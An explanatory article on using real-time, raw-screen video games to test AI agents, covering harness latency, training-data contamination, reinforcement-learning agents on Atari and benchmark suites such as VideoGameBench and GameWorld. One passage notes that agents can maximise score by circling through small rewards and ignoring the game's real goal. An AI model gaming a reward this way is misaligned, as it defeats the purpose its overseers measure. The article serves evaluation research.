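# Real-time video games played from the raw screen as contamination-resistant tests of AI agents

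## What these tests are and what they are said to show

Researchers have long used video games to test artificial intelligence, often by letting a program read positions, scores and maps straight from the game's memory. Raw-screen play is a stricter test in which the agent, like a human player, sees only the rendered frames and controls the game with buttons. Most agents now tested are large general-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, that take text and images and were not built to play one particular game. Supporters of these tests claim that models cannot easily pass by having seen the answers in training, and that play reveals weaknesses that written exams miss.

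### One turn of play

*Praxis Fighter X* is a browser-based shooter in which enemies fire down the screen at the player's ship. A ship that does not dodge is lost within seconds. The game is one of 120 that *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects into a benchmark named AFK-Bench, for "away from keyboard".

In each turn, software called the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with a description of the game and its controls, and usually some earlier frames or notes. The model replies with an action, such as holding the left arrow key for a fifth of a second. The harness turns the reply into a key press in the browser, then takes a new screenshot to start the next turn. One request and its reply make up a model call. The harness determines what the model sees, what it remembers, which tools it has and how its output becomes key presses.

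The game keeps running while the model chooses an action. Latency is the time between sending the model a frame and receiving its chosen action, and Zhao and colleagues measured a median of 6.1 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort. The software connecting the model to the game need not add much to this. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of real-time tasks for agents that work from images, reports medians of 39 to 47 milliseconds for a request and the returned screenshot. If the harness captures a frame at time *t* and the latency is *ℓ*, it presses the key at *t* + *ℓ*, by which time a bullet that was harmless in the frame may have hit the ship. An action chosen from a frame that no longer matches the game is called a stale action. Slow replies also limit how often the model can act. At one action per call, a latency of 6.1 seconds allows about ten actions a minute.

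Harnesses differ in the details of this loop. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on commercial games from the 1990s. Its harness holds a key for a tenth of a second by default and captures the next frame half a second after the action. At every step it prompts the model to update a text scratchpad, the model's only memory beyond the last few frames. The benchmark forbids overlays on the picture and anything read from the game's memory. Zhao and colleagues are slightly less strict. Their harness uses the game state, the program's internal record of details such as positions, health and inventory, to tell the agent when a game has restarted or has stopped for a choice. Their evaluator reads the same record to calculate two scores, but the agent never receives those readings. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent meets the goal. A lost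 game restarts until the agent has used up its allowance of model calls, actions or game time, so an episode can include several attempts, and a win after earlier losses still counts in full. Progress is the fraction of the way to the goal reached by the best attempt in each episode, averaged over episodes.

With a running clock, the game continues during each model call. Researchers can remove latency from the test by pausing the game when the call begins and restarting it when the reply arrives. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pauses its 34 browser games by default so that scores reflect the quality of decisions and not the speed of replies. One strong harness's success rate on those games falls from 84.1% to 42.9% when the clock runs. A running clock also makes the score depend partly on the speed of the provider's servers. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this with a clock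 that advances by the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model generates, at the same rate for every model.

Many suites remove the time pressure by pausing the game until the model has answered. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tabulates how benchmarks treat time, lists SmartPlay, BALROG, lmgame-Bench, Learn2Play and GameWorld among them.

Some games stand still between inputs even when the harness doesn't pause them. Zhao and colleagues sorted their games with a script that stops all input for 60 seconds and checks what happens. In 40 of the games, such as *Praxis Fighter X*, the idle player loses health, a life or the whole attempt. In another 40, such as the racing game *Tiny Truck Racing*, the game keeps running but doesn't harm the player, so a slow player loses only time. In the last 40, such as the box-pushing puzzle *Trichromat*, nothing changes until the player acts.

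Pokémon does not require fast responses. A player can put the console down in the middle of a battle and come back to the same menu, so a model that takes a minute over each move can finish the game, though it would not survive the opening of a shooter that keeps running while it thinks. Zhang and colleagues mark both *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Crystal* as needing no real-time responses. Their hand-assigned labels are fallible, which is a good reason to use the 60-second test: they give the same mark to *Warcraft II*, a real-time strategy game, but not to the turn-based *X-COM*. Many of the best-known "real-time" results come from Pokémon, and the phrase can mislead. NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* describes Gemini and Claude playing the game "in real-time", but that refers to the live broadcast on Twitch.

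### Three kinds of contamination

A benchmark score is contaminated when training has given the model help that the test was not meant to measure. For games it is worth separating three forms of this:

- **Answer leakage:** the training data contained the test's questions and their answers.
- **Guide knowledge:** the model learned a game's maps, plot and solutions from walkthroughs and wikis.
- **Practice on the game:** developers trained the model on play of the game in the test, or of close relatives.

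In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly measured answer leakage, a familiar problem with text benchmarks. They cut off each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after 60% of its length and let a model continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the missing 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a general model of about the same size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench that appeared after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate of exact completion was 0.0%. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, it was 20% for the 2024 problems and zero for those of 2025.

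Besides inflating scores, the leak misled researchers about training. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when their training rewarded answers at random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on freshly generated arithmetic, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

Much larger models also reproduce test material from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 software repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced reference repairs or the text of tasks when another model questioned them. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled one four-line change, its file name and the programmer's comment word for word.

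How much contamination matters depends on what the score is for. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares accuracy on original questions with accuracy on paraphrases of them. Models deliberately trained on the test set scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, after a correction for paraphrases that are harder in themselves. Yet the original and paraphrased questions ranked 47 public models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Those models belong to older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current ones. If it does, contamination is a bigger problem for judging whether models can do a task at all than for judging which model does it best. Most claims about games concern whether models can do a task at all.

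A running game resists answer leakage because each frame depends on what the player has already done. In *Praxis Fighter X*, for example, moving left a moment later changes where the bullets are in the next frame. A MATH-500 problem and its answer, by contrast, are the same text every time. The game has no fixed answer string that training data could contain, and a model that had memorised one player's key presses would soon be pressing them in the wrong situations.

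The protection comes from this dependence on earlier actions, which some games lack. A puzzle level that never changes can be solved with a fixed sequence of keys, which a website could publish. In one recorded episode of *Trichromat*, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote out nine arrow-key presses and the harness sent them without checking the screen in between. Games made largely of written dialogue are also exposed. In the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, part of *lmgame-Bench* (2025), models scored higher the more closely their output resembled transcripts posted by fans. The correlation disappeared once the researchers masked names and paraphrased the text. Even an action game is exposed in principle if it has no randomness and the clock is paused, because the same presses on the same frames always produce the same result. If the clock keeps running, variable latency changes the timing of the presses, so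 a recorded sequence no longer works reliably.

None of this applies to the other two kinds. A walkthrough shows which cave to enter, what the boss is weak against and where the key is, none of which depends on how the player has just moved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides and videos for virtually all video games are online and may have reached training data despite their precautions, which include three secret games. Their own scoring compares the agent's screen with images from YouTube walkthroughs. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model screenshots from the six games of lmgame-Bench, and it identified all six. It identified none of the twelve games they had built themselves, though it could infer the rules of half of them from the screenshots.

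The argument that these games have no answer strings to memorize does even less to rule out practice. NitroGen, a model built to play games, learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay video covering more than 1,000 titles. Such a model can learn to jump when a gap approaches without remembering any answers. This is a real skill, and human players also acquire it by practising. But success on a practised game is evidence of ability at that game and perhaps similar ones, and much weaker evidence that the model can cope with something new.

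### Perception, planning and persistence

The second claim concerns weaknesses in perception, planning and persistence. Almost any failure could be attributed to one of these afterward, so each needs to be tied to signs that an observer could identify in a log of the run. The examples below illustrate these signs. They mostly involve models from 2025, so they don't show how well current models play.

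Perception means correctly identifying what is in the frame. It has failed when what the model writes or does doesn't match the frame, such as when it treats a wall as a doorway. In *Doom II*, Zhang and colleagues watched Gemini 2.0 Flash empty its gun into an enemy that was already dead. When the game runs in real time, the observer has to compare each action with the frame the model received, because comparing it with the screen at the moment of the keypress would make any action based on an outdated frame look like a perception error.

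Planning is choosing subgoals and putting them in a workable order. A planning failure is visible when the model describes the scene correctly but walks to the locked door before fetching the key, or gets a box permanently stuck in a corner by pushing it there.

Persistence means pursuing a goal over many steps and changing approach when something fails. The clearest sign that an agent lacks it is repeating a failed action unchanged. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models kept moving into a wall after receiving feedback that they had hit it, re-explored areas, or stopped before reaching the goal with steps remaining. Software can count some of these failures without a human judge. *AsgardBench* (2026), a test of household tasks in a simulator, automatically ends a run when the agent repeats an action or a short series of actions too often, or fails too many times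 in a row.

Researchers disagree on how to classify repetitive loops. *OSReward* (2026), in which people label the failures of computer-using agents, classifies them as failures of reasoning and planning. Wang and colleagues classify repeated illegal moves as a failure to keep track of the situation. Classification is hard because the cause of a loop can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues report that in the first room of *Link's Awakening*, every model noted that the exit was at the bottom of the screen, then pressed "down" repeatedly wherever the character stood. This counts against persistence because it is a repeated failed action, but the cause could equally be perception, if the model misjudged where its character was. Counting such signs shows how often a model gets stuck, but finding out why requires an experiment that changes one thing, such as supplying the character's position as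 text.

*OSReward* also has a category for action errors, where the plan is right but the click lands in the wrong place. Any log of play needs a separate column for these errors, or they will be counted as one of the other three types.

### The two claims and what would count against them

People often claim that games in general resist contamination. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* observed that a model trained on internet data may only be remembering answers, and introduced an arena in which models play one another. Its opening event was a chess tournament, even though centuries of chess games have been published. The claim has a better basis for raw-screen play, but only against answer leakage. It would be less credible if a model did well on a famous game and much worse on a ROM hack of it, a fan-made modification that keeps the rules and often changes the map and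 the story. It would also be less credible if scores rose with the amount of published advice on each game, or if models trained on recorded play lost their advantage on titles outside their training. Since a modified game may simply be harder, a drop in score needs a control, such as human players who know neither version.

Ouyang and colleagues expect games to reveal weaknesses that fixed sets of questions miss, as tests of computer use in live environments have done. If scores on text benchmarks closely predicted scores in games, the games would not be exposing hidden weaknesses. If a failure went away when researchers changed only the clock or the harness, it would be wrong to attribute it to the model's perception or planning.

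A clumsy interface could also cause failures that have nothing to do with the model. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues wrote three simple practice games, and one of the researchers finished all three through the same interface, with the same frames and command format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit all ten targets in the clicking game but only one of ten in the dragging game, and the interface cannot explain the second result.

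In lmgame-Bench, 40% of runs by models that take images did no better than random play when they had no supporting harness. A score this low shows that the model cannot yet play the game, but not whether it misread the screen, planned badly or gave up. The second claim is about the difference between these causes.

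## Results from agents trained by reinforcement learning

Before general-purpose models played games, researchers used reinforcement learning to build agents that learned one game at a time by playing it. Such an agent starts by pressing buttons more or less at random. Each press produces a new frame and a reward, usually the change in the game's score, and a learning algorithm makes presses that led to more reward more likely. Nobody supplies correct moves, so learning can take millions of attempts.

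Agents trained by reinforcement learning have not read walkthroughs or wikis, so their scores cannot come from knowledge of game guides. They practise on the game they are tested on, and usually on nothing else. Their results therefore show how well an agent can play from practice alone, and how much of that skill remains when the game changes.

### Atari and the deep Q-network

Much of this research used the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The games run at 60 frames a second for a human player, but the emulator waits for the agent to act. Search algorithms that tried out moves in saved copies of the game took about 15 seconds over each choice. One scored 290,700 on *Asterix*, compared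 with 987 for the best learning agent tested.

Bellemare and colleagues also gave one agent the console's entire 128-byte memory instead of the picture. It did no better than the agents that saw the screen. The researchers suggest that the picture has a structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits.

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari games from pixels. They used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which reuses the design, gives the details. The software shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 pixels, removes the colour and stacks the last four frames into one input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single frame of *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, which the stack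 does show. The software then repeats each chosen action for four frames, which is known as frame skipping. At normal speed DQN would make 15 decisions a second, far more than the general-purpose models in AFK-Bench can.

For each possible action the network outputs a number, Q, which estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q. After a step with reward *r*, the training algorithm compares the old estimate with a better-informed one:

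*r* + 0.99 × (highest Q in the new situation)

The algorithm then adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The agent takes some actions at random so that it keeps trying new things. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million steps. The algorithm also clips every reward to +1, 0 or −1, which lets the same settings work for games with very different scoring but prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

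Training lasted 200 million frames per game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) equates this to about 38 days of continuous play.

### Human-normalised scores

Points in *Breakout* and points in *Pong* are not comparable, so researchers convert each score to a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score from random button presses, and "human" is the average score of a professional games tester. An agent at 0% plays no better than random button presses, and an agent at 100% matches the tester.

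In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, DQN scored 401.2, the tester 31.8 and random play 1.7. DQN therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, which gives DQN a result of 1,327%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past several deadly obstacles before scoring anything. The tester scored 4,366.7, while DQN and random play both scored 0, so DQN's result is 0%. Random presses almost never reach the first reward, so DQN had no rewards to learn from.

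Across the 49 games, DQN's median human-normalized score was 93.5% and its mean was 241.1%. The mean is pulled up by a few games in which the human tester scored only slightly more than random play. In *Boxing*, the tester scored 4.3 points and random play scored 0.1, so DQN's 71.8 points gave it a normalized score of 1,708%.

The human reference scores used in the formula also vary between papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* lists 15,693.4 points for the human player in *Ms. Pac-Man*, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 6,951.6. Both credit Mnih and colleagues. Under the formula, DQN's 2,311 points come to 13% with the first figure and 30% with the second.

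The tester's scores are a low standard, whichever table one uses. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, applied the same formula to human world records and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with roughly 200% for Rainbow, a successor to DQN. When they used the world records instead of the tester's scores as the human baseline, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%. The records took hours of play, while agents usually had to stop after 30 minutes, but removing that limit in their own runs raised Rainbow's median only from 2.61% to 2.83%. Machado and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about points, because in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards and ignoring what a human player would call the goal.

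DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) beat the human tester's score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports this result but disputes the word "superhuman", for the same reasons Toromanoff and colleagues gave.

Agent57 needed a huge amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored 3,094 on *Alien* after a billion frames, less than half the human tester's score, and 252,890 after 90 billion, which would take about 47 years to play at normal speed. The paper's newer agent, MEME, scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, the amount originally used to train DQN. The long training was therefore partly due to weaknesses in the algorithms of the time, though 200 million frames is still about 38 days of play.

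### Fast games and long games

Atari games paused while agents chose their actions, so those results don't show whether a trained agent can keep up when the game does not wait. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena* in which each team raids the other's base. The agents received only pixels and game points. In a tournament, they won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. They acted 15 times a second, and the original version had no added reaction delay. DeepMind later trained agents with a delay of about a quarter of a second, and those still beat strong players.

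Two other famous systems received data about the game instead of the raw screen. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game *Dota 2* in 2019, received about 16,000 values describing the game at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, received lists of units and their properties.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both had limits on speed. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, 7.5 times a second, and reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts typical human visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds. AlphaStar could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, with a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing and acting. Because of these limits, the two systems are reasonable evidence about decisions under time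 pressure. The systems are hardly evidence about perception, because the game program had already identified every object for them.

The *Quake* agents are the better precedent for raw-screen play. A network that could only play Capture the Flag processed a moving three-dimensional scene and responded in time. This limits what raw-screen play can prove, since an agent can evidently perceive and act quickly in one game without any general ability.

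More recent work has turned to longer tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. It then trains the agent on play predicted by that model. The algorithm handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, though a separate agent was trained for each. It was also the first to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without examples of human play. However, the *Minecraft* agent received its health and inventory as numbers, so it did not play strictly from the raw screen.

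Its successor, Dreamer 4, meets the stricter condition. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it attempts the diamond task from pixels with mouse and keyboard actions, and must craft its tools through the game's menus. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recorded play, without practising in the game. Each test starts in a newly generated world, so a memorised route to a diamond would not help.

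*Pokémon Red* is a long game without the time pressure. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a simple training environment for the game and a baseline agent. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes recent agents that clear the first two of the game's eight gyms with the help of engineered observations and heavy reward shaping, which means adding points for intermediate steps. Training still often collapsed into repeated actions, pointless menu presses or wandering.

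Another team, which included David Rubinstein and Peter Whidden, went further and finished the game in February 2025. They used a network of fewer than ten million parameters, again with scripted help and values read from memory.

Mudireddy and Patibandla chose smaller goals: leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle against the rival. Their software masks parts of the map and has several layers of protection against loops, so reinforcement learning agents also fall into the repetition that observers of general-purpose models count as a lack of persistence. If the software breaks the loop, the agent should not get credit for persisting.

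### Memorised button presses

A high score could come from learning the game or from learning only the situations that came up during training. Bellemare and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, so they tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. But the agent still trained on each of the 50 games before being tested on it, so the split guarded against algorithms tailored to particular games but not against memorised levels. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers did not apply even this split consistently, and that some tuned their settings separately for each game.

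The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and in the original environment each game always began in the same state, so repeating a sequence of button presses always produced the same result. To show how an algorithm could exploit this, Machado and colleagues tested one named the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried and their results, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for something better. It does this without learning to recognize bullets or enemies in general.

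After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on *Asterix*, compared with 3,501 for DQN. On *Space Invaders*, it averaged 1,432 points, compared with 673 for DQN. It did worse than DQN on the other three games in this comparison, but in an earlier test with a different protocol, it beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

The remedy is to add a little randomness to the controls. With "sticky actions", the environment repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking its new one. A stored sequence soon goes wrong, whereas an agent that watches the screen can correct itself. The Brute's score fell to 308 on *Asterix* and 148 on *Space Invaders*. DQN's scores changed little, to 3,123 and 687, so it had not been relying on fixed sequences. Sticky actions thus made it possible to tell the two kinds of agent apart by their scores.

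Many researchers had instead started each test with a random number of idle frames. Machado and colleagues point out that everything after the opening is still deterministic, and that methods like the Brute still do well. They also considered letting the game run without waiting for the agent, but results then vary between machines, and the game becomes deterministic again if it and the agent communicate fast enough. Sticky actions became common practice, and *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used research library, turns them on by default.

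### Altered games and unseen levels

Sticky actions change the timing of play but not the game itself. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard agent, A3C, on *Breakout* and tested it, without further training, on versions with the same physics but a different layout. In one version, with the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.60 points, while their own system, which learns rules about how objects affect one another, averaged 41.42.

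This comparison is weaker than it looks. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the number used to train DQN, and its score on unaltered *Breakout* is not reported, so the size of the drop is unknown. The rival system received a list of objects and never had to read the screen. When Kansky and colleagues gave A3C the object information too, its average score with the raised paddle rose to 11.10, but the standard deviations were 17 and 20 points, so the increase doesn't establish that perception was part of the problem.

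*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) trained an A3C agent on *Breakout* until it scored over 400, more than ten times the human tester's score. The agent then scored at most 3 on altered versions of the game, and further training that started from the old network did not solve the problem. It had apparently learned to play the game only as it looked during the original training.

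Procedural generation, in which a program builds levels from random numbers, gives researchers as many test cases as they want, whereas altering a game by hand gives only a few. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used it for CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character runs right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, and tested all of them on new levels from the same generator. The agents saw the screen with two small squares added in a corner to show the character's speed. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by the type of network used in DQN and by a deeper one.

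| Training levels | DQN-type network, practised levels | DQN-type network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents were nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The new levels came from the same generator and were no harder on average, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Training on more levels closed it, and the deeper network needed far fewer levels than the other. Mazes were harder to generalise from. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of those and 68.1% of new ones, and a sizeable gap remained even after training on 20,000 mazes.

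Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to a suite of 16 games called Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, which imitated how Atari agents train, agents played the levels in a fixed order, starting from the first each time and advancing only after completing the current level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like steady progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

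*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had already found large gaps between training and test levels in other games, and concluded that a test of whether an agent can play a game must include several variations of it. The CoinRun results are especially clear evidence for using held-out levels, because the two agents that scored highest on practised levels did worst on new ones.

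Researchers could hold back CoinRun levels for testing because they knew exactly which levels each agent had trained on. Outsiders rarely know what a general-purpose model was trained on, so they may have to hold back whole games.

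## Benchmark suites that score general-purpose models on many games

A benchmark suite tests several models on many games under one set of rules. Zhang and colleagues released VideoGameBench in May 2025 to test whether general-purpose models could finish commercial games from the 1990s. They held back three whole games to measure how well agents play unfamiliar ones.

### VideoGameBench

The suite has 23 games for the Game Boy, the Game Boy Color and MS-DOS, the operating system of older PCs. Developers can use 13 of them while building an agent. The other ten form the test: *Doom II*, *Kirby's Dream Land*, *Link's Awakening*, *Civilization*, *The Need for Speed*, *The Incredible Machine*, *Pokémon Crystal* and three games whose titles and genres are secret. The secret games run on a private server, and Zhang and colleagues judged them about as hard as the rest.

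Some of the prompts that explain a game's goal and controls give models a lot of help. The *Doom II* prompt explains how to recognise a door and how many key presses make a quarter turn. Other prompts contain mistakes. The *Pokémon Crystal* prompt describes the opening of *Pokémon Red*, and the prompt for the MS-DOS games mentions a red mouse-aiming grid that was not on the screen. Zhang and colleagues disclose the grid error, but nobody knows how much either mistake affected the scores.

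To track progress without reading the game's memory, the researchers collected images of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from YouTube walkthroughs. Software reduces each image to a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that barely changes when the picture changes slightly. It also hashes every frame of the agent's game and, by default, counts a checkpoint as reached when the frame's hash differs from the checkpoint's by fewer than 12 bits. The score for a game is the point in the walkthrough where the agent's furthest checkpoint appears, as a percentage of the video's length. The *Kirby* walkthrough lasts about 19 minutes and the first checkpoint is worth 4.8%, so an expert reaches it in about 55 seconds. The method works poorly when a checkpoint changes only a small part of the screen. In *The Incredible Machine*, for example, a tiny picture of a textbook is the only sign that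 the player has completed a level.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick once on each of ten games. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the first checkpoint in *Kirby*, and GPT-4o scored 0.9% in *Pokémon Crystal*. The other 48 scores were zero, including all 15 on the secret games. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.48% across the ten games, and GPT-4o averaged 0.09%.

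Many of these runs were short. The official limit is 20 times the length of the walkthrough, but to save money the researchers stopped a run after a final "game over", after 100 steps on an unchanged screen, or after about $30 without a new checkpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at *Pokémon Crystal* cost $4.78. The same model had finished the similar *Pokémon Blue* in a public playthrough, which took 406.5 hours over two attempts according to *SpeedrunBench* (2026). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tools and extra information in the public run's harness, but that run's far larger budget could also explain part of it.

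VideoGameBench Lite pauses the game during each model call and uses three of the ten test games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 1.6%, compared with 0.48% on the full benchmark. Its average rose only because it covers three games instead of ten. In both versions, the model scored 4.8% on *Kirby* and zero on the other two games. Pausing may have helped GPT-4o and Claude, which scored zero on *Kirby* in real time and reached the first checkpoint with pauses, though each result comes from a single run.

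Zhang and colleagues describe three types of failure. The first is a gap between knowing and doing, which is how they classify the repeated "down" presses in *Link's Awakening*. The second is misreading the screen. GPT-4o, standing next to a character it needed to talk to, concluded that they had already talked, although no dialogue had appeared. The third is poor planning and memory. In *Doom II*, GPT-4o overwrote its scratchpad notes on where it had been and walked back and forth between the same areas. One of the researchers, who had no gaming experience, finished that level in under 20 seconds.

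Some of the difficulty was basic and not specific to these games. In one of the suite's practice games, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a total of 250 actions to solve ten small mazes, each of which takes fewer than ten steps, and it solved only five.

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the original five models. Its scores show how models from early 2025 played under strict rules, so they can't be used to estimate how current models would play.

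### GameWorld

Ouyang and colleagues released GameWorld in April 2026. It tests agents on 170 short tasks rather than whole games, with five tasks in each of 34 browser games. A task might be to collect a certain amount of a resource in a *Minecraft* clone. The agent can take at most 100 actions, and the game pauses during each model call.

The evaluator reads the score from the game state, which the agent never sees. Each task has a starting value and a target, from which the evaluator calculates progress:

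progress = (best value − starting value) / (target − starting value)

The result is limited to the range 0 to 1. If the agent loses, the game restarts. The agent keeps its best progress but has only its remaining actions to use.

Thirteen models took part. Some controlled the keyboard and mouse directly, while others chose named actions such as "move left", which software turned into fixed key presses. Five models did both, making 18 model-interface pairs. For those five, average progress differed by less than two percentage points between the two interfaces, so translating a decision into the right key press was not their main obstacle. Some other models lost actions to formatting errors. With named actions, 8.3% of the actions from GLM-4.6V, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were invalid, mostly because its replies contained no usable command.

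Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a success rate of 21.2% and average progress of 41.9%. GPT-5.2 followed with 20.6% and 40.6%. Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of two Qwen models on both interfaces to see how much such figures vary by chance. The standard deviation of progress was between 0.5 and 1.1 points. If other models vary as much, chance could account for Gemini's 1.3-point lead in progress.

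The table gives average progress in each type of game for the lowest- and highest-scoring of the 18 pairs, and for a human novice.

| Type of game | Lowest pair (%) | Highest pair (%) | Human novice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 20.3 | 33.5 | 55.5 |
| Platform | 24.4 | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| Puzzle | 26.1 | 56.2 | 63.1 |
| Runner | 49.0 | 55.6 | 72.0 |
| Simulation | 1.7 | 21.1 | 62.0 |
| All games | 30.6 | 41.9 | 64.1 |

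Runner games, in which the character moves forward by itself and the player dodges obstacles, barely separate the models. Puzzles separate them by 30 points, so they strongly influence the overall ranking. A suite with a different mix of games could rank the models differently. In the arcade games, for instance, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B made more progress than Gemini 3 Flash (31.4% against 26.3%).

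The human figures come from two computer-science postgraduates with the same limit of 100 actions. The novice, who had never seen the games, succeeded at 55.3% of the tasks. The expert, who had studied the rules and practised the controls, succeeded at 77.1%. The baseline is rough because it has only one person at each level of experience, but in April 2026 every model was far below even the novice. Later that year, newer models in better harnesses passed the novice in paused play, and the best success rate, 84.1%, was also above the expert's.

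### Suites that keep the game running

A suite that pauses its games while the agent chooses an action cannot measure whether the agent keeps up. *Gym-Anything-RT*, from October 2026, tests this with 100 small games written for the purpose. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on an on-screen keyboard that rotates irregularly in three dimensions, so each key may have moved by the time a click lands.

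Coding agents running GPT-6 Astra built the games from puzzles, demonstrations and earlier research found online. For each game, an agent also wrote a solver that uses the game's hidden state, which proves that the task is possible. Separate agents then audited the result and looked for ways around the time pressure, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, or repeating motion that would let a player plan every action in advance. A prepared sequence of presses, like those the Brute stored for Atari games, should therefore fail. GPT-6 Astra is behind the whole process and is also one of the models under test, which could make the games unusually easy or hard for it.

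Each game has a counterpart with the same goal and controls but no need for quick reactions. In the counterpart of the keyboard game, the keys stay still while the agent decides. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra on its highest reasoning setting passed 9% of the real-time games and 66% of the counterparts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% and 57%, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna passed 1% and 17%. When the researchers instead paused the original games between actions, Astra passed 75% of them.

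One of the researchers tried 20 randomly chosen real-time games, seeing each for the first time, and passed nine (45%). With so few games, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 26% to 66%, but even its lower end is well above Astra's 9%. The researcher averaged 2.2 minutes per game, compared with 7.2 for Astra.

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) instead uses a commercial game, *League of Legends*, in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base and each player controls one character, called a champion. The suite appeared in November 2026 and has 36 tasks, each with a different champion and a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. An agent might have to buy a certain item, reach a certain level or destroy a tower. It sees screenshots, uses the mouse and keyboard, and may send at most 100 replies, and the match never pauses. An evaluator reads the game's data feed to check 82 subgoals across the tasks,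 and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's subgoals.

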